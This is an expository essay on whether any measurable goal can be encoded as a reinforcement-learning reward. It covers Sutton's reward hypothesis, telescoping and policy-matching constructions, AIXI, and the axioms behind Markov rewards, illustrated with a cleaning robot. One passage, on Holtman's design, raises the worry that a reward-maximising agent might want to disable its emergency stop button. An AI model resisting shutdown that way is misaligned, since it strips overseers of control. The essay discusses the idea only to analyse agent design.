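# Reward-Signal Maximisation as a General Model of Goals: Whether Any Measurable Goal Can Be Encoded as a Reward

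## What does it mean to treat a goal as the maximisation of a reward signal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in its environment, meaning everything it interacts with, without being shown the right actions. At every step the agent receives one number, the reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. For example, a designer who wants the agent to learn to win at chess gives it a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

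This practice assumes that a designer can restate whatever she wants done as a number for the agent to increase. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated this assumption for all goals in 2004, as the reward hypothesis. A narrower claim is that every measurable goal has a matching reward signal. A goal is measurable if someone can compute how fully it has been achieved from what the agent, or a person judging the agent, observes. Whether the narrower claim is true depends a good deal on what "matching" means, which takes some vocabulary to define.

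### A robot in two rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a flat with only a hall and a kitchen, both dirty at the start. At each step the robot observes which room it is in and whether the floor there is dirty, then either vacuums or crosses to the other room. Vacuuming always cleans the floor, which then stays clean. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it cleans a dirty floor and 0 at every other step.

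The robot's *history* is the sequence of observations and actions it has had, and it gets longer with every step. A *state* is more compact. It describes the present situation in enough detail to predict what follows from each action. Here the state is the robot's location and the condition of both floors, which makes eight possible states. The robot observes only part of the state, because it cannot see the kitchen floor from the hall, but if it remembered its history it could often work out the rest. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or after each history, and it may leave some choices to chance.

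In a *Markov decision process*, the next state and the next reward depend only on the current state and the action. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines one using six parts: the states, the actions, a rule for rewards, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor, and the probability of starting in each state. Where the world seems to violate the Markov condition, Abel notes, a modeller can typically satisfy it by including the last few steps of history in the state.

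"Reward" can mean either the *reward signal*, which is the number the agent receives at each step, or the *reward function*, which is the rule that assigns those numbers. The agent receives only the signal, and a faulty dirt sensor can make that signal differ from what the designer's intended rule would give. A reward is a *Markov reward* when it depends only on the latest step. A robot vacuum's reward of 1 for vacuuming a dirty floor is Markov, because it depends only on whether the floor was dirty and the robot vacuumed it in that step. A bonus for finishing the flat with only one crossing between rooms is not Markov, because the number of crossings depends on earlier steps.

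What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. Usually the sum is discounted: a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, scales down later rewards. Since chance may affect what happens, the quantity that matters for a policy π is the average return over everything that might occur:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and E is the expected value. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite even if the steps never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

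Suppose the robot starts in the hall and γ is 0.9. If it vacuums the hall, crosses to the kitchen and vacuums there, its rewards are 1, 0, 1 and its return is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If it crosses first, vacuums the kitchen and comes back to vacuum the hall, its rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1 and its return is 0.9 + 0.729, or about 1.63. With γ at 1, both routes have a return of 2. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal. Two owners could specify the same rewards but use different values of γ because one is in more of a hurry for the robot to finish.

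A *utility function* assigns one number to a whole history, by any rule. The discounted return is a special kind of utility function that adds up discounted rewards step by step. An owner who looks over the flat in the evening and marks the robot's day out of ten is also using a utility function, but it is not obvious that such a mark can always be broken into rewards for single steps.

### The reward hypothesis

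Sutton's claim is about everything people have in mind when they speak of "goals and purposes". He holds that any of it can be "well thought of" as an attempt to maximise "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides, traces the wording to a 2004 page on Sutton's website and a 2017 online lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) credit both men in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. The field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, also includes this claim.

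*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works through the hypothesis phrase by phrase. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, or over lotteries among histories when chance is involved. These preferences are defined without reference to the environment. The robot's owner prefers histories with clean floors in whatever flat the robot is in, and the flat only limits which histories are possible. In a talk reported in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (Hadi, 2026), Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, granted that there is no consensus on this starting point and that the philosopher Ruth Chang has argued against it on the ground that some values have no common measure. He still found preferences general enough to be hard to reject as a place to begin.

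The word "expected" means that only the average counts. If we ignore discounting, a robot that cleans two rooms every day scores the same as one that cleans four rooms on half the days and none on the others. Many owners would prefer the steady robot, but the average does not reflect that preference.

"Cumulative sum" means that a goal is split into rewards that are added together. A clean kitchen contributes the same amount whether it is the robot's first success of the day or its fiftieth, unless the state records how many came before. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step, so that one formula covers the discounted sum (a constant below 1), the plain total and the long-run average (always 1), and tasks that come in separate rounds (0 whenever a round ends). The signal is also "scalar", a single number, so if the owner cares about quiet as well as clean floors,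 someone has to decide how much noise to accept in exchange for a clean kitchen.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can receive reward. In the subjective case, the reward is already present in the agent's observations or the agent can compute it from them, as when the robot's own dirt sensor supplies the 1. In the objective case, an outside observer supplies the reward, as when the owner presses a button on her phone because she likes what she sees. She may see much that the robot cannot, so her goal can concern things that never appear in the robot's observations.

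As for "maximisation", it does not require the agent to reach the maximum. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, quote Sutton and Barto to the effect that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". (One participant at Abel's talk, Hadi reports, pointed out that the passage appears in a 2015 draft of the textbook and dropped out of the 2018 edition.)

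Most of the claim's meaning depends on the remaining phrase, "well thought of", which Bowling and colleagues turn into a test. For every pair of policies, the goal must rank one at least as high as the other exactly when the reward does, comparing how the two have done from some point in time onwards. A reward that passes *expresses* the task. If the robot's owner ranks hall-first above kitchen-first, and kitchen-first above standing still, then returns of 1.81, 1.63 and 0 put those three policies in her order. The test is strict, since a reward that put the best policy on top but ranked all the others wrongly would fail. It is also lenient, since it requires only that the two rankings agree, whether or not anyone's goal consists of a reward or came from one.

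### Why it matters for the study of intelligence

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals" in the world. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising a reward. If so, an agent that could maximise any reward would be fully intelligent by McCarthy's definition. Bowling and colleagues explicitly conclude that succeeding at reinforcement learning would be enough to succeed at building AI. Sutton argued similarly in conversation with Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He called reward "a modern way to formulate the goal", so that a general computational ability to maximise it makes a system intelligent "almost by definition".

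Hanson doubted the "reward is enough" hypothesis, a later and bolder relative of the reward hypothesis. He objected that it is hard to identify the reward when children learn to speak, and that Sutton and his co-authors had little to say about the internal models a learner needs. Sutton replied that reward specifies the problem and was never meant as a method for solving it. This answers the objection about models, but it is a weaker answer to the one about children, because a problem nobody can state in rewards is not yet a reinforcement learning problem.

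The inference from McCarthy also depends on all goals being expressible as rewards. If some cannot be, an agent that could maximise any reward would still be able to achieve the rest, and we would need to know how important the exceptions are.

### Reward as part of what the agent perceives

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most thorough attempt to build a theory of intelligence on this basis. It starts from an informal definition close to McCarthy's, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent then needs some way to know what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining it in words would require an agent that understands language, which even dogs and cats mostly do not. Legg and Hutter therefore add a channel with the simplest possible meaning, a number that indicates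 how good the agent's present situation is.

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent a perception made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fifty-cent coins land. A correct guess wins a dollar. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and none and two each come up a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice after a while and change its guess. The goal of winning the game is in the environment's rule for giving rewards, not in the agent.

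The agent's goal in a narrow sense is always more reward, but in a broad sense it can be anything, because anything can cause the reward. Legg and Hutter compare the agent to a trained animal, which only ever works for treats but learns whatever trick the trainer has picked in order to get them. A slightly odd consequence is that a flat that yields rewards to the cleaning robot for removing dirt is a different environment from a physically identical flat that yields rewards for leaving furniture undisturbed. This is almost the reverse of the picture in Bowling and colleagues' paper, where the goal comes first and stays fixed while environments vary.

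To turn the framework into a measure, Legg and Hutter need to compare rewards across time. They reject an ordinary discount factor. With γ at 0.95 an agent looks about 20 cycles ahead, since its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), and for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which lets them add up rewards without discounting. Writing V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, they define its universal intelligence as

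Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments of this kind. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight and simple environments count for most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does one complicated thing superbly and nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher.

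The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier as an ideal to reason about. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K, and even if K were known, the calculation over futures would be too large to carry out.

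Legg and Hutter's framework is weaker evidence for the reward hypothesis than it may seem. They remark that with a little imagination one can express seemingly any game, problem or test in it, and they illustrate this with the coin game, but they don't prove it. They chose to include the reward channel, and their definition of intelligence excludes any goal that the channel cannot carry. The framework also takes the reward as given. A perception might be the pair (warm, 1.0), and the mathematics is the same whether the 1.0 came from a comfortable room or a broken thermometer.

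### Existence, delivery and pursuit

"You can encode that goal as a reward" may mean any of three things, and people slide between them easily.

The weakest claim is that some reward function expresses the task, meaning that it ranks policies as the goal does. This is a mathematical claim, so it can be true even if nobody knows the function or could build a device to compute it. Bowling and colleagues address this version.

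Claiming that the reward can be delivered is more demanding, because some person or instrument must be able to compute the number and get it to the agent while it is learning. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that most research presumes a meaningful reward at every moment in any environment, usually because a person has programmed a function from observations and actions to numbers. He argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if each new environment needs such a function in advance. According to Hadi, when Abel was asked how the reward hypothesis relates to the question of where rewards come from, he replied that the two can be addressed independently, although they bear on each other. If a goal is measurable, someone can by definition compute how far the agent has succeeded, but that leaves open when they can do so and what resources that takes.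 The robot's owner can tell at a glance whether the kitchen is clean, but if she gets home at six, the robot has been working since morning without a reward.

A further claim, pursuit, is that an agent trained on the reward will go after the goal. AIXI pursues reward itself almost by definition, because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises reward. For ordinary agents, a learning algorithm uses rewards to adjust a policy, and the resulting policy depends on the algorithm and on the situations that came up in training. In many systems the finished policy does not take the reward as an input, so a robot's manufacturer can switch off the reward signal before the robot leaves the factory.

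In his thesis, Abel moves from a claim about existence to a claim about training in consecutive sentences. He first writes that one can define any goal-driven task by a reward function that is positive when the agent satisfies the goal and non-positive otherwise, which means that such a function exists. He then adds that the right reward function can also elicit open-ended behaviours such as balancing a pole, but eliciting a behaviour also requires delivering the reward and training the agent successfully. Abel acknowledged that he was assuming the reward hypothesis and that it deserved a fuller philosophical treatment. Four years later, in the *Three Dogmas* paper, he and his colleagues urged the field to be open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

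In practice, too, some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the robot trained in a flat where only the kitchen was ever dirty, with the right reward function and a sensor that worked perfectly. It may have learned to clean dirty floors or to drive to the kitchen and vacuum, and every reward it received in training is consistent with both.

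## How is a measurable goal turned into a reward signal?

The weakest claim, that a suitable reward exists, has strong support. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, wrote that a reward function can encode "any formal problem or sequence of problems". The word "formal" limits the claim to problems with a definite test of success. For these problems, one line of algebra can define the reward.

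### Paying for each change in the score

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot has a utility function u that scores every history, finished or unfinished. After each step she pays the robot the change in its score:

r_t = u(h_t) − u(h_{t−1})

Here h_t is the history after t steps and h_0 is the empty history, before anything has happened. Over n steps the rewards add up to

[u(h_1) − u(h_0)] + [u(h_2) − u(h_1)] + … + [u(h_n) − u(h_{n−1})] = u(h_n) − u(h_0)

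In this telescoping sum, every score between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the empty history scores 0, the total reward equals the final score. This holds for every history, so it also holds on average, and expected reward ranks policies in the same order as expected utility.

Bowling and colleagues use this construction to show that their version of the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" for any preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity). Those conditions guarantee that there is a utility function whose average ranks lotteries in the same order as the preferences. A measurable goal already has a score, but if the average of that score does not reflect the preferences of the goal's owner, she needs to rescale it before turning it into rewards.

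In one example, the goal is to visit both rooms within six steps, and the robot starts in the hall. The owner gives half a mark once the robot has seen one room and a full mark once it has seen both. If it has seen only one room by step six, the score drops to 0, and the score doesn't change after step six. Robot A vacuums twice and crosses at step three, so it first sees the kitchen at step four. Robot B stays in the hall.

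| Step | A's score | A's reward | B's score | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

B gains half a mark at the start and loses it at the deadline. Because the scores in between cancel, the owner can set them however she likes. She could keep them all at 0 until step six and give the whole reward then. The ranking of policies would be the same, but the robot would get no feedback until the end.

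These rewards are not Markov. At step six B observes a clean hall and vacuums it, as it did at step two, but this time it loses half a mark. Whoever computes the reward has to remember the step number and whether the robot has seen the kitchen.

### The price of a discount factor

The sum above has no discounting in it. If the agent scales down the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), the owner can cancel this by dividing each payment by the same factor:

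r_t = [u(h_t) − u(h_{t−1})] / γ^(t−1)

With γ at 0.9, the reward for A's second half-mark becomes 0.5/0.729, or about 0.69, and B's penalty becomes about −0.85. Discounting brings them back to 0.5 and −0.5, so the returns are still 1 and 0.

So the construction still works with discounting, but the rewards grow quickly. At step 50 the owner divides by 0.9^49, which multiplies the reward by about 175. At step 100 the factor is about 34,000. Errors grow by the same factor, so if she misjudges the score by a hundredth of a mark at step 50, the reward is off by 1.75, which is more than the whole task is worth. A γ of 0.99 slows the growth, but the factor still rises from about 1.6 at step 50 to about 150 at step 500. A task with no time limit therefore needs rewards with no upper limit, which Legg and Hutter rule out by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1.

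If the task always ends at step six, the owner can avoid any correction by giving the whole score as reward at that step. Discounting then multiplies every policy's expected score by about 0.59, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When a designer supplies the rewards, Bowling and colleagues instead have the designer apply any discount beforehand, and the agent adds up what it receives. If the goal involves no discounting, no correction is needed.

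### Paying for the right actions

A second construction needs no score and works for any policy π. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what π would do and 0 otherwise. An agent that always follows π receives the highest possible total reward, so π is optimal.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, uses this policy-matching reward to answer an objection to his design for an agent with an emergency stop button. The agent plans in an imagined world where the button has no effect on it, then takes the same action in the real world. A critic might argue that the button could reduce the agent's reward, so a clever enough agent will want to disable it. Holtman replies that only the agent in the imagined world has that reward function. Anyone who insists on describing the real agent as a reward maximiser can give it the policy-matching reward instead, and then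 stopping when someone presses the button earns the maximum reward. He remarks that we can declare any behaviour economically rational in this way.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a designer lists one or more acceptable actions for each state, a Markov reward can make the optimal policies exactly those that take only listed actions. The reward is 0 for a listed action and −1 for any other. This method can encode any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but not a policy that has to be random. For example, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three actions are optimal, then so is playing rock every time.

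If "expressing a task" only meant making the desired policy optimal, this would be enough for every policy without randomness. Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" on that definition, and I think the definition also allows rewards that work badly in practice. Suppose π cleans the hall, crosses, cleans the kitchen, and then vacuums on the spot forever. With γ at 0.9, following π earns 10. A robot that cleans both rooms just as quickly but then drives back and forth matches π only for the first three steps and earns 2.71. Another robot cleans the hall and then drives back and forth without ever cleaning the kitchen. It matches π every time it leaves the hall for the dirty kitchen, so it earns about 5.74, more than twice as much as the robot that cleans both rooms.

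### What a non-trivial version must demand

The same trick works on the first construction, because the owner's score could count the steps at which the robot agreed with π, and the telescoping sum would turn that count into rewards. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories.

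"Coherence arguments" hold that whatever you care about, you do best by giving it consistent numerical values and maximising their expected sum. Some people had concluded from these arguments that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reply, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but holds that Shah missed a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also argues against his conclusion, while granting that even a creature that just twitches is maximising something. Shah and his critics therefore agree that any behaviour maximises some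 utility function. If the same is true of rewards, calling something a reward maximiser tells us nothing about its goals.

One remedy is to require that the goal concern the effects of actions, not the actions themselves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this in its measure of how far a system pursues a given goal. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The score measures how much better we can predict the mouse's move by supposing that it is trying to reach the cheese than by tossing a coin. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

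On the same measure, a mouse that always turns right scores 0 for cheese, because the cheese hypothesis predicts its moves no better than the coin does. But if "turning right" could count as its goal, it would score the full 0.69, and so would any creature with a fixed habit. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that definitions based on behaviour are still too permissive without further qualification. It accepts that the proof may rule out saying that a stone wants cheese, but argues that much depends on what "affecting" a utility function means.

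A theory of reward should let rewards depend on actions, since an owner may care how her robot moves. But it should require that someone can write the reward down from the goal before knowing which policy is best. The policy-matching reward fails this requirement because it can't be computed without a finished policy. Bowling and colleagues raise the related objection that defining goals by behaviour leaves no role for intelligence except carrying out the policy that defines the goal. Holtman adds that training an agent on the policy-matching reward is possible in theory but may take a completely impractical amount of time.

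The reward should also rank all the policies, as Bowling and colleagues' test requires. Skalse and Abate note that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex problem such as robotics, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

Finally, the reward should still work when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". A suitable reward exists for any one environment, but the designer has to work out in advance which states allow a return. They prove that no single ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment. In their view, this goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, because much of its purpose is to let people specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped.

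### What "measurable" requires

First, the score must be computable. The goal "write a program that never stops running" does not meet this requirement. An observer can see a program stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The goal is clear and has a utility function, but nobody can build a device that always gives the right reward.

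Computing the score also takes memory. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute the telescoping reward, because in general it depends on the complete history. The cleaning robot has four possible observations (two rooms, each clean or dirty) and two actions, so there are 8^50, or about 10^45, possible histories of fifty steps, too many to store a separate score for each. Many goals need far less memory. For "visit both rooms within six steps", it is enough to remember the step number up to six and whether the robot has visited the kitchen yet. A Markov reward needs no memory of earlier steps, and Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states which preferences allow one.

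The third requirement is an observer who can detect whatever the goal depends on. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, that observer is the agent itself for a subjective goal and the designer for an objective one. Suppose the owner wants the robot not to wake the baby, but the robot has no microphone. The robot's sensor readings can be identical on two evenings while its rewards differ, because the owner heard crying on one of them. She can measure the goal, but the robot can't, so the reward is its only evidence of whether it woke the baby.

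An objective goal can also ease the memory problem. Bowling and colleagues point out that the designer's record of the situation may contain more than the agent needs to predict what comes next. If she keeps a tally of the rooms the robot has visited, a reward that depends on the robot's past can be computed from the latest entry in her record alone. They mention that this setting covers several common ways of conveying a goal, including demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Her record does not help with goals about things that no one observes, such as dust behind a cupboard that nobody moves.

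"Measurable" has a different meaning in probability theory, where a utility function is measurable if, for every number b, the set of histories that score at least b has a probability. This makes it possible to define an average score, whether or not anyone can find out what a history scores. For example, the goal "visit the kitchen infinitely often", scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, is measurable in this sense, but no observer could ever confirm success or failure, because any finite record is compatible with both.

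### Goals that never finish

The telescoping argument relies on a final score, but a goal such as keeping the flat clean for good never produces one. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask which policy is ahead from some step onwards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, score the endless history directly. They take AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs up every computable environment, and replace its sum of rewards with a utility function over histories, so the environment needs to send only observations.

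*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) describes an earlier proposal that gave a single utility to the entire sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter work out when an agent with this kind of utility is well defined. Their condition is that the utility function be *continuous*, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of any history determines its score to within any chosen margin. Discounted reward meets this condition. For example, with γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 50 can add at most about 0.05 to the return. The goal "visit the kitchen infinitely often" does not meet it, because no opening stretch determines whether the goal will be achieved.

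Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, and it also fixes the telescoping sum. The owner can give each unfinished history the lowest score that any of its continuations could end up with. As the history grows, some continuations are ruled out, so this guaranteed score never falls, and continuity ensures that it converges to the score of the endless history. If the owner rewards the robot with each rise as it happens, the rewards are never negative and add up to the full score minus the score guaranteed at the start. Wyeth and Hutter use the same approximation from below in a proof about how closely a computer could estimate the agent's expected utility.

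If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent has a button that gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it. Pressing at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting, so pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a larger reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses, because that history scores 0 but can agree for its first million steps with one that scores almost 1.

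The button already pays a reward that ranks all the policies correctly, so this example does not refute the claim that a reward exists. The problem is that no policy maximises that reward. A discount factor of 0.9 would restore a best policy, which is to press at step 4 for a return of about 0.55, but it would also add a preference for earlier reward that the button's owner may never have had.

Endless histories raise another problem because some environments that AIXI considers stop producing observations partway through. Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to treat the missing probability. The first interprets it as the chance that the agent dies, so the designer must decide what a history that ends early is worth. The second interprets it as ignorance about what comes next and assumes the worst continuation.

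Whether an ending means death or ignorance can reverse the agent's decision. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a one-half chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1. If an ending means death with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better. If an ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, because no lower reward is possible in this environment. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the risky policy is better. The two readings agree when 0 is among the possible rewards and none are negative.

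It also matters whether scores are bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that, like AIXI, gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment. De Blanc showed that if the agent's utility function has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so there is no ranking of policies by expected utility for a reward to encode. The proof relies on several assumptions, one of which he called "not-so-plausible". Wyeth and Hutter's condition excludes this case, because a continuous utility function is always bounded when the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations.

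All of these results take the utility function as given. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth doubts that it is easy to write one that is both safe and useful.

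## Which preferences can be written as a step-by-step reward?

An owner usually finds it easier to say which of two outcomes she prefers than to write down a utility function. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can represent such comparisons. Their four conditions, the vNM axioms, are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history, but a Markov reward requires a fifth condition.

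### The four axioms

The same policy can produce different histories by chance, so the owner has to compare *lotteries*, which are gambles with known odds. Ranking the outcomes is not enough, because preferring x to y and y to z doesn't determine whether she would choose y or a coin toss between x and z (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*).

*Completeness* means that for any two lotteries, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone offered an apple or a banana may want the apple or not mind which she gets, but completeness rules out her being unable to compare them.

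*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If she likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, she must like the apple at least as much as the chocolate. A household can break this rule even if every member obeys it. Suppose three flatmates vote on which room the robot should clean. Ann ranks the rooms kitchen, hall, bathroom. Ben ranks them hall, bathroom, kitchen, and Cara ranks them bathroom, kitchen, hall. Majorities then prefer the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the bathroom, and the bathroom to the kitchen. No reward can express this goal, because three numbers cannot each be larger than the next in a circle.

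*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same alternative, at the same odds, does not change which one a person prefers. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two identically weighted coins. Heads wins an apple on one coin and a banana on the other, and tails wins chocolate on both. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, however the coins are weighted, because her choice makes no difference if the result is tails, and if it is heads, she would rather have the apple.

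*Continuity* means that there is always a break-even point. If someone ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, the coin can be weighted so that she is indifferent between a certain banana and a toss for the apple or the chocolate. The axiom is harder to accept when one outcome is terrible. If someone prefers two euros to one, and one euro to being run over, the axiom requires her to accept some risk of being run over, however small, for the extra euro. People do seem to accept such a risk when they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop.

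Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks lotteries by its average:

A ≽ B if and only if E_A[u] ≥ E_B[u]

Here A ≽ B means that the owner likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. The proof also shows that we can find it by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst a utility of 0, and every other outcome its break-even probability. If she likes a banana exactly as much as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.7.

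Because the theorem holds in both directions, anyone who judges lotteries by their average score satisfies all four axioms. A measurable goal comes with a score, so the axioms exclude it only if its owner cares about something other than the average score, such as the worst case. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) notes that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, the four axioms are also exactly what a history-based reward requires.

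### A fifth axiom for Markov rewards

Write t for a single step, meaning one observation and one action, and t·A for the lottery A with that step put in front. A Markov reward gives the step a fixed value r(t), whatever comes before or after it, and a discount γ(t) then scales down everything that follows. Putting t in front of two lotteries should therefore shrink the gap between them by the factor γ(t):

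u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues wanted to state this condition using only the owner's preferences, which contain no numbers. Their method is to move the negative terms across:

u(t·A) + γ(t)·u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)·u(A)

If we divide both sides by 1 + γ(t), the weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The equation then becomes a statement that the owner is indifferent (written ~) between two lotteries:

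p·(t·A) + (1 − p)·B ~ p·(t·B) + (1 − p)·A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t))

This is the *Temporal γ-Indifference* axiom. It must hold for every step t and all lotteries A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether you spend the evening at a concert or doing the ironing, and you must choose which of the two to put a half-hour queue before. If γ is 1 for queueing, you don't care which, because you are equally likely to queue either way and the delay does no harm. If γ is 0.5, you would rather queue before the ironing. You become indifferent only if the activity with the queue has a two-thirds chance of happening, whichever one that is.

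The Markov Reward Theorem, which has a computer-checked proof, is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the empty history has utility 0,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

for every step t and history h, and the average of u ranks lotteries as the owner does. One line confirms that utilities of this form satisfy the fifth axiom:

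u(t·A) − γ(t)·u(A) = r(t) = u(t·B) − γ(t)·u(B)

Rearranging this gives the equation with four terms above. To go from the axiom to the formula, we set B to the empty history. The equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A), so the reward for a step is the utility of a history containing only that step.

The goal of seeing both rooms of the flat, at half a mark per room, fails the axiom. A single step in the hall is worth the same as a single step in the kitchen, so the gap between them is 0. But if the robot has just been in the kitchen, a step in the hall is worth half a mark more than another step in the kitchen. The axiom requires this second gap to be γ times the first, which is 0. Again, keeping a tally of the rooms visited solves the problem.

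### Recovering the numbers from preferences

Suppose the owner cares about two kinds of step. In step c the robot finds a dirty floor and vacuums it. In step d it finds a clean floor and drives to the other room, which makes a noise she dislikes. The empty history, in which the robot does nothing, has utility 0, and she sets the utility of a single c at 1. She then reports three break-even points.

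| She is indifferent between | and a lottery of | so |
|---|---|---|
| c | 5/9 chance of c·c, otherwise nothing | u(c·c) = 1.8 |
| nothing | 1/5 chance of c, 4/5 chance of d | u(d) = −0.25 |
| nothing | 1/3 chance of c, 2/3 chance of d·d | u(d·d) = −0.5 |

The rewards are the utilities of the single steps, so r(c) = 1 and r(d) = −0.25. For the discounts, the theorem gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)·r(t), and therefore

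γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

This makes γ(c) = 0.8 and γ(d) = 1. After the robot cleans a floor, the owner cares a little less about what it does next, but a noisy drive doesn't change how much she cares.

These four numbers determine how she must rank every history made of such steps. Clean, drive, clean is worth 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25 + 1) = 1.6, while drive, clean, clean is worth −0.25 + 1.8 = 1.55. If she prefers the second, her preferences break one of the axioms and no Markov reward can express them.

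Bowling and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm that sorts the one-step and two-step histories by preference, searches for the break-even probabilities and applies the formula. The cleaning robot has eight kinds of step, so the algorithm has to find only sixteen utilities, compared with one for each of the roughly 10^45 fifty-step histories. The formula divides by 0 if a step is worth 0 on its own, but the owner can then put a different history after that step and see how much that history's value shrinks.

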